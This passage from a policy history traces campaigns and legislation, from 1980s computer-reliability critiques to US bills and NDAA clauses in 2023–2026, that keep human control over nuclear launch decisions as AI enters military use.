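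John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In August 1985 he wrote on an electronic bulletin board that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a particular program could not be written and debugged. He suspected that the critics opposed American defence policy and had looked for arguments afterwards. Parnas replied that he was making a weaker claim. He accepted that someone might write a correct program, but said that nobody could know with confidence that it met its specification or that the specification was right.

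McCarthy's objection holds against the boldest critics. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, for example, claims that no one could ever build a computer reliable enough to decide on an automatic launch. Parnas's version is harder to answer, and it applies especially well to nuclear weapons, because a government needs to know that the software works before relying on it. Modern AI has changed the details of his argument more than its substance. A machine-learning system often has no complete specification for engineers to check it against.

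### False alarms and a lawsuit

CPSR's members could study real failures of the warning computers. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes one from 3 June 1980. At 1:26 a.m., screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then more. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. But NORAD's own displays showed no attack, and the numbers shown elsewhere followed no logical pattern. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds, but another false warning followed three days later.

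Engineers traced the fault to a single chip in a machine that relayed messages from NORAD. To test the line, the machine constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced the zero with random digits, and the system had none of the standard checks that would have caught the error. Seven months earlier, an operator had mistakenly fed a tape of a simulated attack into the live warning system.

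Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles on any of these occasions, because people had time to see that something was wrong and the procedures required confirmation from independent sensors. He worried more about a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning and one side's alert might set off the other's. Nobody had ever tested the two countries' systems together at high alert. The doctors' federation IPPNW heard parts of an early version of this article at its fourth congress and printed them in October 1984, so computer scientists and disarmament groups were working together on computer error almost forty years before the present campaign.

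Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, objected to the deployment of American cruise missiles there. On 29 February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, seeking a declaration that maintaining a launch-on-warning capability in peacetime was unconstitutional. He argued that the warning would leave too little time for anyone to judge competently, so a computer error could start a war. This, he argued, would take away Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces.

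A district court dismissed the case that July without examining the policy itself. Johnson appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985), whose judges questioned both sides on 10 July 1985. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said officers had conferred 3,703 times in eighteen months about something warning sensors had picked up. John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether courts should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (an 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans). He relied on the "political question" doctrine, under which judges leave certain matters to Congress and the president.

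Penrose said that a president could commit forces to limited combat without Congress, and that a nuclear launch would be limited in time. A judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." But one of the judges also suggested that being able to respond quickly might be a powerful deterrent. Brisson accepted that Congress could resolve only the first of Johnson's objections by approving the policy. She thought no vote could make it lawful for the president to hand the decision to a computer.

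Johnson never obtained his declaration, and the United States still keeps the option of launching on warning. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* described a system that would leave the launch decision entirely to machines, although American procedure reserved that decision for the president. Johnson, unlike other critics, recognised that a human would formally make the decision, but he argued that this would mean little if there was no time to think. Campaigners today make much the same complaint about AI decision support.

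### The 1987 law

The U.S. Congress legislated on one part of the problem, missile defence. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (Public Law 100-180), which became law on 4 December 1987, forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or otherwise support command systems that would let certain missile defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The rule appears in a note to title 10, section 2431 of the United States Code.

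The section covers only defences that attack a ballistic missile in its boost phase, while the rocket motors are burning, or in its post-boost phase, when it releases its warheads. These phases last only minutes, so designers had the strongest reason to automate there. The law does not apply to defences that intercept warheads later in flight or to the launch of American nuclear weapons.

The wording is strict within that narrow area. An "affirmative" decision requires a human "in the loop", who must approve the action, rather than one "on the loop", who only supervises the system and can step in. The ban also applies from the planning stage. But Congress did not define the appropriate level of authority, or say how much time or information the person must have. An officer who approved whatever the computer recommended would seem to satisfy the requirement.

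It is unclear how much credit CPSR deserves for the law. The group had helped make unreliable software a public issue, but its early guidelines barred it from lobbying for specific legislation. Its membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89. Finn and DuPont find that arguments about the reliability of military software became much less persuasive after the Cold War ended. Many founders became less active or left, and the group turned to privacy, free speech and other internet issues. It dissolved in 2013.

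### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute began work the following year. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. They were mainly interested in the risks of advanced AI, and in 2015 the Institute organised an open letter against autonomous weapons. It also worked on nuclear weapons from early on, but at first it put little emphasis on any connection between them and AI.

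In 2016 the Institute supported a campaign to persuade investors to sell their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. That April the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced at one of the Institute's conferences that the city would withdraw its billion-dollar pension fund from such companies. In 2017 the Institute gathered more than 3,000 scientists' signatures for a letter supporting the negotiations that produced the TPNW. The letter argued that scientists had a special responsibility for nuclear weapons because scientists had invented them, which was also the idea behind Pugwash.

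The Institute then created an award for people who had helped to prevent catastrophe. The first, in 2017, honoured Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The second honoured Stanislav Petrov. Both men had died, and each family received $50,000. In 2022 the award went to scientists who had studied nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. In 2023 the Institute also gave about $4 million to ten new research projects on the effects of nuclear war.

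By then the Institute had begun to connect its work on AI and nuclear weapons. In July 2023 it released a short film, *Artificial Escalation*, in which rival states' AI systems drive a crisis towards nuclear war. That November, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) set out the Institute's recommendations to the US government. The Institute asked the United States to bar AI from the highest-risk military decisions, or at least restrict it very tightly, and to require meaningful human control at every step of a nuclear decision. Chaudhry and Klein thought a human involved only at the end would probably fail to stop an escalation.

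Their other demands went much further than the bill that the Council for a Livable World had endorsed six months earlier. They wanted the United States to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, expand its crisis hotlines, strengthen the NPT and reinforce the norms behind the TPNW. They also called for a law requiring meaningful human control over any military decision that could kill, since a conventional war can turn into a nuclear one. Finally, they wanted the Pentagon to test AI rigorously before buying it and the government to fund research into AI's risks for nuclear command.

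The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) came out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks between experts from the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, held from January 2022 to December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the meetings, and the Institute was one of the main funders. Like the Pugwash meetings, the talks brought together people from rival countries whose governments were finding it harder to speak to one another.

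The Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published their proposals in February 2025. They asked the five governments to declare jointly that humans would remain responsible for nuclear decisions and the systems that support them. AI could support decisions, but the launch command should be physically separate from the early-warning and decision-support systems. A state that used probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source of information to check it against. The five would also promise not to use AI to attack or deceive one another's nuclear command systems, and they might eventually create an international agency to set standards.

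These proposals were more modest than those of 2023. The framework allows AI a role in nuclear decision support and contains no call to renounce first use. Its readers included officials in Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington, so it had to be something all five states could sign. It also lists ten reasons they might refuse, including secrecy, mistrust and the fear of losing an advantage. The Institute and its partner conceded that asking these states to reveal their algorithms might be "utopian", and deferred transparency to the distant future.

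### Why AI safety organisations cared

The broadest reason was a concern with *existential risks*, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many people in AI safety came to AI through this concern, which also covered nuclear war. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

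This reason alone does not explain why an organisation founded mainly to deal with AI should spend much on nuclear weapons. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in ten from AI that escapes human control. These are rough guesses, and a nuclear war that did not wipe out humanity could still kill billions. But someone who accepted Ord's figures and cared only about extinction would spend most of the money on AI.

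The case becomes stronger if AI makes nuclear war more likely. Chaudhry and Klein share the disarmament groups' fears about opaque software, automation bias and the use of AI to find hidden missiles, but they put more weight on AI systems outside the nuclear chain. If each side's software reacted to the other's, both sides might escalate even though neither government wanted a war, and commanders would defer to the software to avoid falling behind. Hackers could use AI to find weaknesses in nuclear command systems, or to trick and blackmail the people who run them.

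Chaudhry and Klein also warn that a convincing fake video of a leader preparing a nuclear attack might push an adversary to respond with nuclear weapons before anyone could check the video. This direct route to war is less plausible because the American launch procedure begins with satellite and radar data, which a video cannot alter. A fake would be more dangerous if it appeared during a crisis and made officials more willing to believe an ambiguous warning.

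These arguments let the Institute use nuclear risk to support its wider aims. Chaudhry and Klein conclude that the United States should audit and license advanced civilian AI, because nuclear policy alone cannot deal with disinformation and cyberattacks. An arms control specialist could agree with everything they say about launch decisions without accepting that conclusion.

AI safety organisations could also point to nuclear treaties as an example of rival governments agreeing to limit a dangerous technology. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. The agency that the Institute and its partner proposed in 2025 would begin with AI in nuclear command and might later take on a global role.

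The comparison is imperfect because software is much harder to verify than missiles, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. An agreement on AI in nuclear command would therefore test one of the hardest parts of governing AI in general. If the five powers found a way to reassure one another about this software, they might be able to use the same method for other kinds of AI.

### Who paid

Money also brought the two communities closer. The MacArthur Foundation had been the largest private supporter of work on nuclear policy, with more than $100 million in grants between 2014 and 2020. By most estimates it supplied between a third and a half of foundation funding for the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, with its final grants running until about the end of 2023. Its goal had been to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and an outside evaluation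 had found no clear path to it.

The loss was severe for a small field. Foundations had been spending perhaps $50 million a year in total on nuclear security, so a research programme's survival could depend on a few grants. Some of the remaining money came from older supporters, such as the Carnegie Corporation of New York, but a growing share of the interest came from donors concerned with existential risk. Many of them were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good.

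Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $3 million in 2017 for research on nuclear winter. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, set up a nuclear programme and hired Carl Robichaud, who had managed the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants. In 2022, Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, opened a fund for global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war.

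The Future of Life Institute had become rich in the meantime. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it digital coins that the Institute valued at about $665 million, more than ten times what all foundations spent on nuclear security in a year. Most of the Institute's work was still on AI, but even a small part of this money was significant for nuclear groups.

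The Institute partnered with the Federation of American Scientists and paid for the February 2025 workshop on AI in nuclear command. The workshop was the first in a series on AI and global risks that would end with a summit in spring 2026. In the published report, the Federation thanked the Institute for its "generous support" but did not give the sum.

The Federation's recommendations dealt mainly with how the government should decide whether to use AI in nuclear command. It found that the United States had no agreed guidance for judging such proposals, and it asked officials to write some. It recommended keeping AI out of launch authority and the other most sensitive parts of the system. Before adopting AI elsewhere, it said, the government should check whether a simpler change would bring the same benefit at less risk. If the aim is to give a president more time, for instance, a different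 nuclear doctrine might work better than faster software. The Federation also called for talks with other nuclear powers and better training for the people who would work with AI.

The report also suggests that campaigners might win support from more people across the political spectrum by talking less about ethics and more about AI's tendency to fail. CPSR had made the same choice in the 1980s. This approach is effective at persuading officials who have no objection to nuclear weapons, but the campaigners' argument weakens if the technology becomes more reliable.

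### Did the funders set the agenda?

CPSR's history shows how a group that depends on a few donors may start to work on what those donors care about. In 1990 CPSR could barely pay its staff. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new organisation that campaigned for freedom online, helped to rescue it with $275,000 for work on civil liberties. This was the largest donation CPSR had ever received. According to Finn and DuPont, the group's next newsletter dropped nearly all its usual subjects and reprinted the donor's mission statement. Some long-standing members objected that nuclear weapons had not gone away. The donation was only part of the reason for the change, because the end of the Cold War had already left the group unsure of its purpose.

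The Future of Life Institute chose the subject of the Federation's workshop, and its executive director, Aguirre, wrote one of the three background papers that participants received. Part of his paper repeats the Institute's 2023 briefing almost word for word, including the warning that people would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. Aguirre worded the warning more cautiously, writing that this "may prove" to be so where Chaudhry and Klein had written that "studies suggest" it.

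The Federation says in the report that the views are its authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the funders or participants. Such statements are routine and prove little by themselves, so the report's contents are better evidence. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's Global Risk Program, and his colleague Oliver Stephenson wrote in one of the other background papers that some uses of AI could strengthen control over nuclear weapons. In the third, Wolfsthal argued that people should examine particular uses of AI in nuclear command instead of asking whether it is good or bad. The report also leaves out several things the Institute had asked for in 2023, including a promise of no first use and licences for civilian AI.

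The Institute therefore seems to have influenced which question the Federation studied more than the answer it reached. That influence is still considerable in a field with so little money, because a specialist who spends a year on AI has less time for missile numbers or launch procedures. MacArthur had used the same kind of influence when it made weapons material its priority, and again when it left the field.

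## What did the 2023 US bill on AI and nuclear launch say, and what became of it?

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have written human control of nuclear launches into law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 2894 on 26 April 2023. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on 1 May. Neither version got any further, and both lapsed when that Congress ended. But in December 2024 a weaker statement on the subject became law as part of a defence act, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved an outright ban on letting AI decide on a launch.

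The sponsors called their bill bipartisan, but it had Republican cosponsors only in the House. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors in the 435-member House. In the Senate, it lists Democrats Jeff Merkley and Elizabeth Warren and independent Bernie Sanders.

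### A ban on spending

AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The bill's central clause would have barred the government from spending money, in any year, to use an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch.

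The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapons system, one that selects and attacks targets by itself, from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on such weapons. It specified the version of the directive in force on the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by rewriting the directive.

The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". This is more precise than most uses of the term, but it does not require the person to have enough information or time to control these things well, which is what campaigners usually mean by "meaningful".

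The definition would still have ruled out some real possibilities. Suppose the United States built a "dead hand" like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, officers chose all its targets in advance, and a president switched it on during a crisis. The system would fail the test because the machine would choose when to launch. It would fail whether or not it used AI, because the spending clause never mentions AI, despite the bill's title. A defender of the system might answer that a machine that only sends launch orders to missiles with fixed targets does not select anything, and so is not an autonomous weapons system, but the bill's wording does not settle that point.

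The ban also covered only the use of such a system, so the Pentagon could legally have designed, bought and tested one, whereas the 1987 statute on missile defence had forbidden even planning. The sponsors included no requirement to report to Congress, so members would have had no new way to find out what software the nuclear forces were running.

Much of the bill's preamble comes from the debate over autonomous weapons in conventional war. The sponsors quoted a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which argued that robots lack the compassion and judgement to treat people humanely. They also wanted Congress to declare that nuclear systems outside meaningful human control could not properly comply with international humanitarian law. The argument about compassion fits nuclear weapons awkwardly, because a president choosing from a page of strike plans has no chance to spare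 someone who surrenders, as a soldier might. Supporters of the TPNW would add that no nuclear weapon can comply with that law, whoever launches it.

### The advice a president receives

The bill would have barely restricted decision-support software, because a program that informs a president is not a weapons system and a person still acts on its output. A president who chose from a list of options drawn up by software would still control the target, time, location and manner of use, so the launch would be legal.

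The clause on selecting targets applied only to autonomous weapons systems that lacked human control, so it probably would not have covered a program that proposed targets for officers to approve. The bill also did not limit the president's sole authority to order a launch or the option of launching on warning. It therefore addressed a use of AI that hardly anyone in Washington was defending, but not the uses that specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop would later find more troubling.

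There is a case for leaving warning software out of the bill. Software already merges data from warning sensors, and a bill that restricted it would have needed support from members who thought it made false alarms less likely. A narrow bill let Buck, the Republican sponsor, hold both of the positions he stated in a single sentence, that military AI "can be appropriate for enhancing national security purposes" and that launching nuclear weapons without a human chain of command is reckless.

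### Why turn a policy into a law?

The Pentagon already had a rule of this kind, so it is fair to ask why Congress needed to repeat it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The sponsors said in a press release, reprinted by the Massachusetts local news site Framingham Source, that they wanted to protect the launch process from "any future change in policy" that let AI make the decision. Lieu said the bill would keep a human in control "no matter what happens in the future". An administration can drop a promise made in a posture review by writing a new review, but it needs Congress to repeal a law.

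Events in 2026 made this answer more convincing. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) links a wave of new Senate bills to unease about these changes. The two orders show how quickly an administration can reopen rules that exist only as policy, though both dealt with military AI in general and neither is evidence that the administration wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons.

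The sponsors said the bill would codify the existing policy, but the bill was narrower. The policy covered actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, while the bill covered only launching and targeting. A later administration could have relied on AI alone to tell the president what was happening, contrary to the 2022 promise, without breaking the proposed law.

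The sponsors also relied on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in its defence act for fiscal 2019. The Commission's 2021 final report recommended that the United States declare openly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and press Russia and China to promise the same. The bill would have carried out the first recommendation. It did not require American diplomats to seek the same commitment from other governments, though a statute might have helped them do so more than a policy document would.

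### Who endorsed the bill

The Council for a Livable World endorsed the bill on 3 May 2023, two days after Markey introduced the Senate version. The council's director, Tierney, argued for it mostly on political grounds, but he began with the danger that a nuclear weapon could be "launched by mistake" because of AI. Keeping a human in the launch process was meant to prevent this.

The reasoning depends on the human noticing the mistake, but Tierney did not discuss how someone would notice a mistake in the information on the screen. He also said the Commission had recommended a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process", which is more than the sponsors' quotation supports. The passage in the bill concerns only who may authorise the use of the weapons, but a reader of his statement might easily think the bill covered warning and planning as well.

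In July 2023 Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, one of them based on the AI bill, according to Fox News (2023). The act sets policy and spending limits for the armed forces. Congress passes one every year, so members try to attach proposals that would never get a vote by themselves. Markey's other amendments were meant to advance disarmament and move money from nuclear weapons development to vaccine research. He thus presented the AI limit as part of a disarmament programme, while the Council had stressed that it was compatible with current Pentagon policy.

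Fox News also reported that Kai Bird, a biographer of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, endorsed the amendment after meeting Markey. His endorsement helped the public associate AI with nuclear weapons, but it did not win the amendment any votes, and the amendment did not become law.

These endorsements look more like separate statements of support than a joint campaign. The Council mentioned no partners in its endorsement and asked only that members of Congress add their names. It is easier to find AI safety and arms control specialists lobbying together in an organised way the following year, when they settled for less.

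### Section 1638

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 was a short provision on AI and nuclear weapons. The House passed the act by 281 votes to 140 on 11 December 2024 and the Senate by 85 to 14 a week later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. President Biden signed it on 23 December. The votes were on the whole act, so they don't measure support for the AI provision.

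Encode, an AI policy group that had also worked on a California bill about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, says it helped develop key parts of the section. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says it led a coalition of AI safety researchers, arms control experts, former defence and National Security Council officials, and civil society organisations. It worked with the offices of the armed services committees in both chambers. Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs supported the provision in Congress.

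This is a much closer partnership than the 2023 endorsements suggest, and an AI group led it. But this is Encode's own account, and it does not name the other coalition members, so it is hard to judge how much the arms control experts contributed.

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the provision, which has two parts. The first gives the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. It begins by stating that AI could make early warning and strategic communications more secure, improve planning and help scientists model stockpiled weapons. It then calls for particular care that AI does not increase the risk of these systems being compromised.

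The second part states that it is American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

Section 1638 only declares a policy, whereas the 2023 bill would have forbidden spending. An official who ignored the section would be acting against that policy but not misusing public money. The section's phrase "should not" is open to argument, and it does not define human control. It also protects a different part of the process. Its "positive human actions" are those that *execute* the president's decision, such as crews checking codes and sending launch signals. Congress seems to have assumed that a president would make the decision, but the 2023 sponsors had wanted Congress to say outright that AI should not make it.

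In one respect the new wording went further than the 2023 bill, which had nothing on checking that launch orders are genuine. Congress included the "validation of communications from command authorities" among the safeguards AI should not weaken, which covers the codes that authenticate a launch order. A program that accepted a forged order would be as dangerous as one that reported a threat that didn't exist.

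Supporters described the section as stronger than it is. Encode said it ensured that the final authorisation would remain "firmly under human control". *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, by the AI safety lobbying group Center for AI Policy, said it directed that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". That summary replaced "should" with "must" and added a term that Congress had left out.

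Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the section a turning point because there had previously been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". The claim is fair if it refers to statutes on the weapons themselves. Getting any statement into law after the 2023 bill failed was also an achievement. A later Congress could build on the section, and officials who wanted to resist a risky project could now cite a statute.

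Disarmament groups that use this route accept being tied to other provisions they may oppose. In the same act, Congress told the Pentagon to assess how many nuclear weapons of each type it would need to threaten every target in its current plans, and to allow for more targets over the next ten years. A group could welcome section 1638 and still see the act as a step towards a larger arsenal.

### Three proposals in 2026

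Interest revived in 2026 because of a dispute that had little to do with nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon cut the company off from government contracts. Several Democratic senators responded with bills on military AI, most of which included a nuclear clause.

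Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban. Because the ban is a direct prohibition, it is stronger in form than section 1638.

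It is less clear what "execution" covers. According to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would leave the decision to launch "solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines". But executing a launch comes after deciding on one. Read literally, the clause might stop AI from helping to transmit an order that a president had freely given, but allow it to write the recommendation the president followed. The clause applies only to AI, so it might also not cover older kinds of automatic device, depending on how broadly a court read the statutory definition of AI.

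Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went further on 2 June with her Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. It would bar AI from executing a launch or selecting nuclear targets, with no exceptions, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Before using AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control, the Pentagon would need written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it would have to notify Congress.

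Gillibrand's proposal comes closest of these to regulating the software that informs a president. Liang, the Arms Control Association policy analyst who reported on the bills, told the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft that Congress was right to make the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. His colleague Michael Klare approved of the bill's broad framework.

Others doubted that requiring approval from Pentagon officials would restrain the Pentagon. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González pointed out that one of the officials who could sign the approval was Emil Michael, an undersecretary who has strongly promoted military AI. González also asked what would happen to someone who broke the rules. Klare thought the exceptions in both senators' bills were strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will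 always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

The objection is serious for decision support, where approval is the only safeguard Gillibrand proposed. It matters less for launching and targeting, which no official could approve. Notification would also give Congress a way to learn what the Pentagon was installing, which the 2023 bill did not provide.

Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that another proposal, the HALO Act, would write into law the existing policy of keeping humans in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

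### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June included a ban on using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the draft's AI provisions came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text from the start, so its supporters did not need to win a vote on an amendment.

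Slotkin saw this as evidence that the issue was no longer partisan. A week before the committee met, she expected her own bill to be in the draft and said that a proposal would not have made it in "if it were a controversial thing", according to *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, an article by the Washington news site NOTUS. The article also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had urged new Air Force officers to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". This was a change from 2023, when no Republican senator would co-sponsor Markey's bill.

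The committee chose a narrower rule than Gillibrand's and left out her ban on AI targeting. The table compares the measures' provisions on nuclear weapons.

| Measure | Launch by machine | AI selecting nuclear targets | AI in warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No federal money without human control | No federal money without human control | No limit |
| Section 1638 | Against stated policy | No mention | Encouraged, with care |
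| Slotkin's bill | Ban on AI executing a launch | No limit | No limit |
| Gillibrand's bill | Ban on AI executing a launch | Ban | Written approval by a senior official |
| Senate committee's draft | Ban on AI making the decision | No ban | No ban |

The committee's word "decision" suits the purpose better than Slotkin's "execution" because it names the act that everyone agrees a person should perform. It also makes it harder to avoid the question of how software influences that decision. If a president approves the first option on a list ranked by software, a lawyer could say that the president decided and a campaigner could say that the software did, and the quoted ban doesn't settle the disagreement.

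Elsewhere in the draft, the committee did address people relying too much on machines. It adopted a proposal by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, that would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. Another section would create a record of AI failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. These measures cover military AI as a whole, but they could produce the kind of evidence missing from the argument over nuclear decision support.

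Much of the outside support also concerned military AI in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, welcomed the draft for its rules on reviewing AI models and reporting failures in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress called for strong limits in the final act on grounds of safety, ethics and law. The Arms Control Association's analysts explained and commented on the nuclear clause. The nuclear ban seems to have advanced mainly because senators were already writing rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it was the easiest of these rules to agree on.

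Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, who were among those who had pressed hardest for limits, then voted against the bill that contained them. The draft authorised $1.15 trillion in defence spending, 28 per cent more than the previous year's act (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet*, 2026). Slotkin claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI but objected to the size of the budget and the committee's silence on the war in Iran (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Gillibrand also listed AI oversight among her successes but opposed the bill over its cost (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill*, 2026).

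The House armed services committee instead told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and AI, and left most of the details to the department. Liang thought in the summer that this difference made it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. A compromise in the House's favour would again leave the matter to Pentagon policy, which the 2023 sponsors had wanted to stop an administration from changing.

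The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers' negotiators had agreed on. By then the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had grown into a package of nine divisions, including a water resources act and a forestry act. Both chambers still had to vote on the package. If the negotiators kept the Senate's clause and the president signed the act, the United States would have its first binding statutory ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, more than three years after Markey and Lieu proposed one.

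## How did the two communities come to sign joint declarations?

While the lobbying in Congress favoured the narrowest demand, people from both communities signed much broader texts, which no legislature had to pass. In February 2024 they signed an open letter that treated nuclear weapons and AI as separate dangers. By July 2026 they had signed a single declaration calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, a treaty on AI in nuclear command and a way to slow down AI development. Two other texts came in between, one almost entirely about nuclear weapons and the other almost entirely about AI.

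### An open letter on four threats

The Elders (2024), a group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior UN officials, released the letter jointly with the Future of Life Institute on 15 February 2024. The two organisations warned of the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned" AI, and asked politicians to think beyond the next election. For each threat, they made a request. They asked governments to relaunch nuclear arms control talks and to start building the global governance that would make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*. The letter doesn't mention AI in nuclear command, and its requests on nuclear weapons and AI were too general for a minister to act on.

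The call for long-view leadership brought together people from AI safety and nuclear diplomacy. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports that more than 130 public figures had signed by the launch. The total later passed 2,600. Tegmark, Tallinn and Aguirre signed for the AI safety side, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI. Signatories who knew nuclear diplomacy included Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Elders told their partners that they had then made a series of short films about the four threats with the Institute. At least four of the Nobel peace laureates who signed in 2024 went to Rome two years later.

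### Chicago, July 2025

The next text began among physicists. Nobel laureates meet young scientists every year at Lindau in southern Germany. At the 1955 meeting, eighteen laureates warned about nuclear weapons in the Mainau Declaration, named after a nearby island. In 2024, the physics laureates David Gross and Brian Schmidt started a new Mainau Declaration, which 104 laureates signed. Gross wanted to do more. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself*, he, Schmidt and Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the university, began planning a larger meeting.

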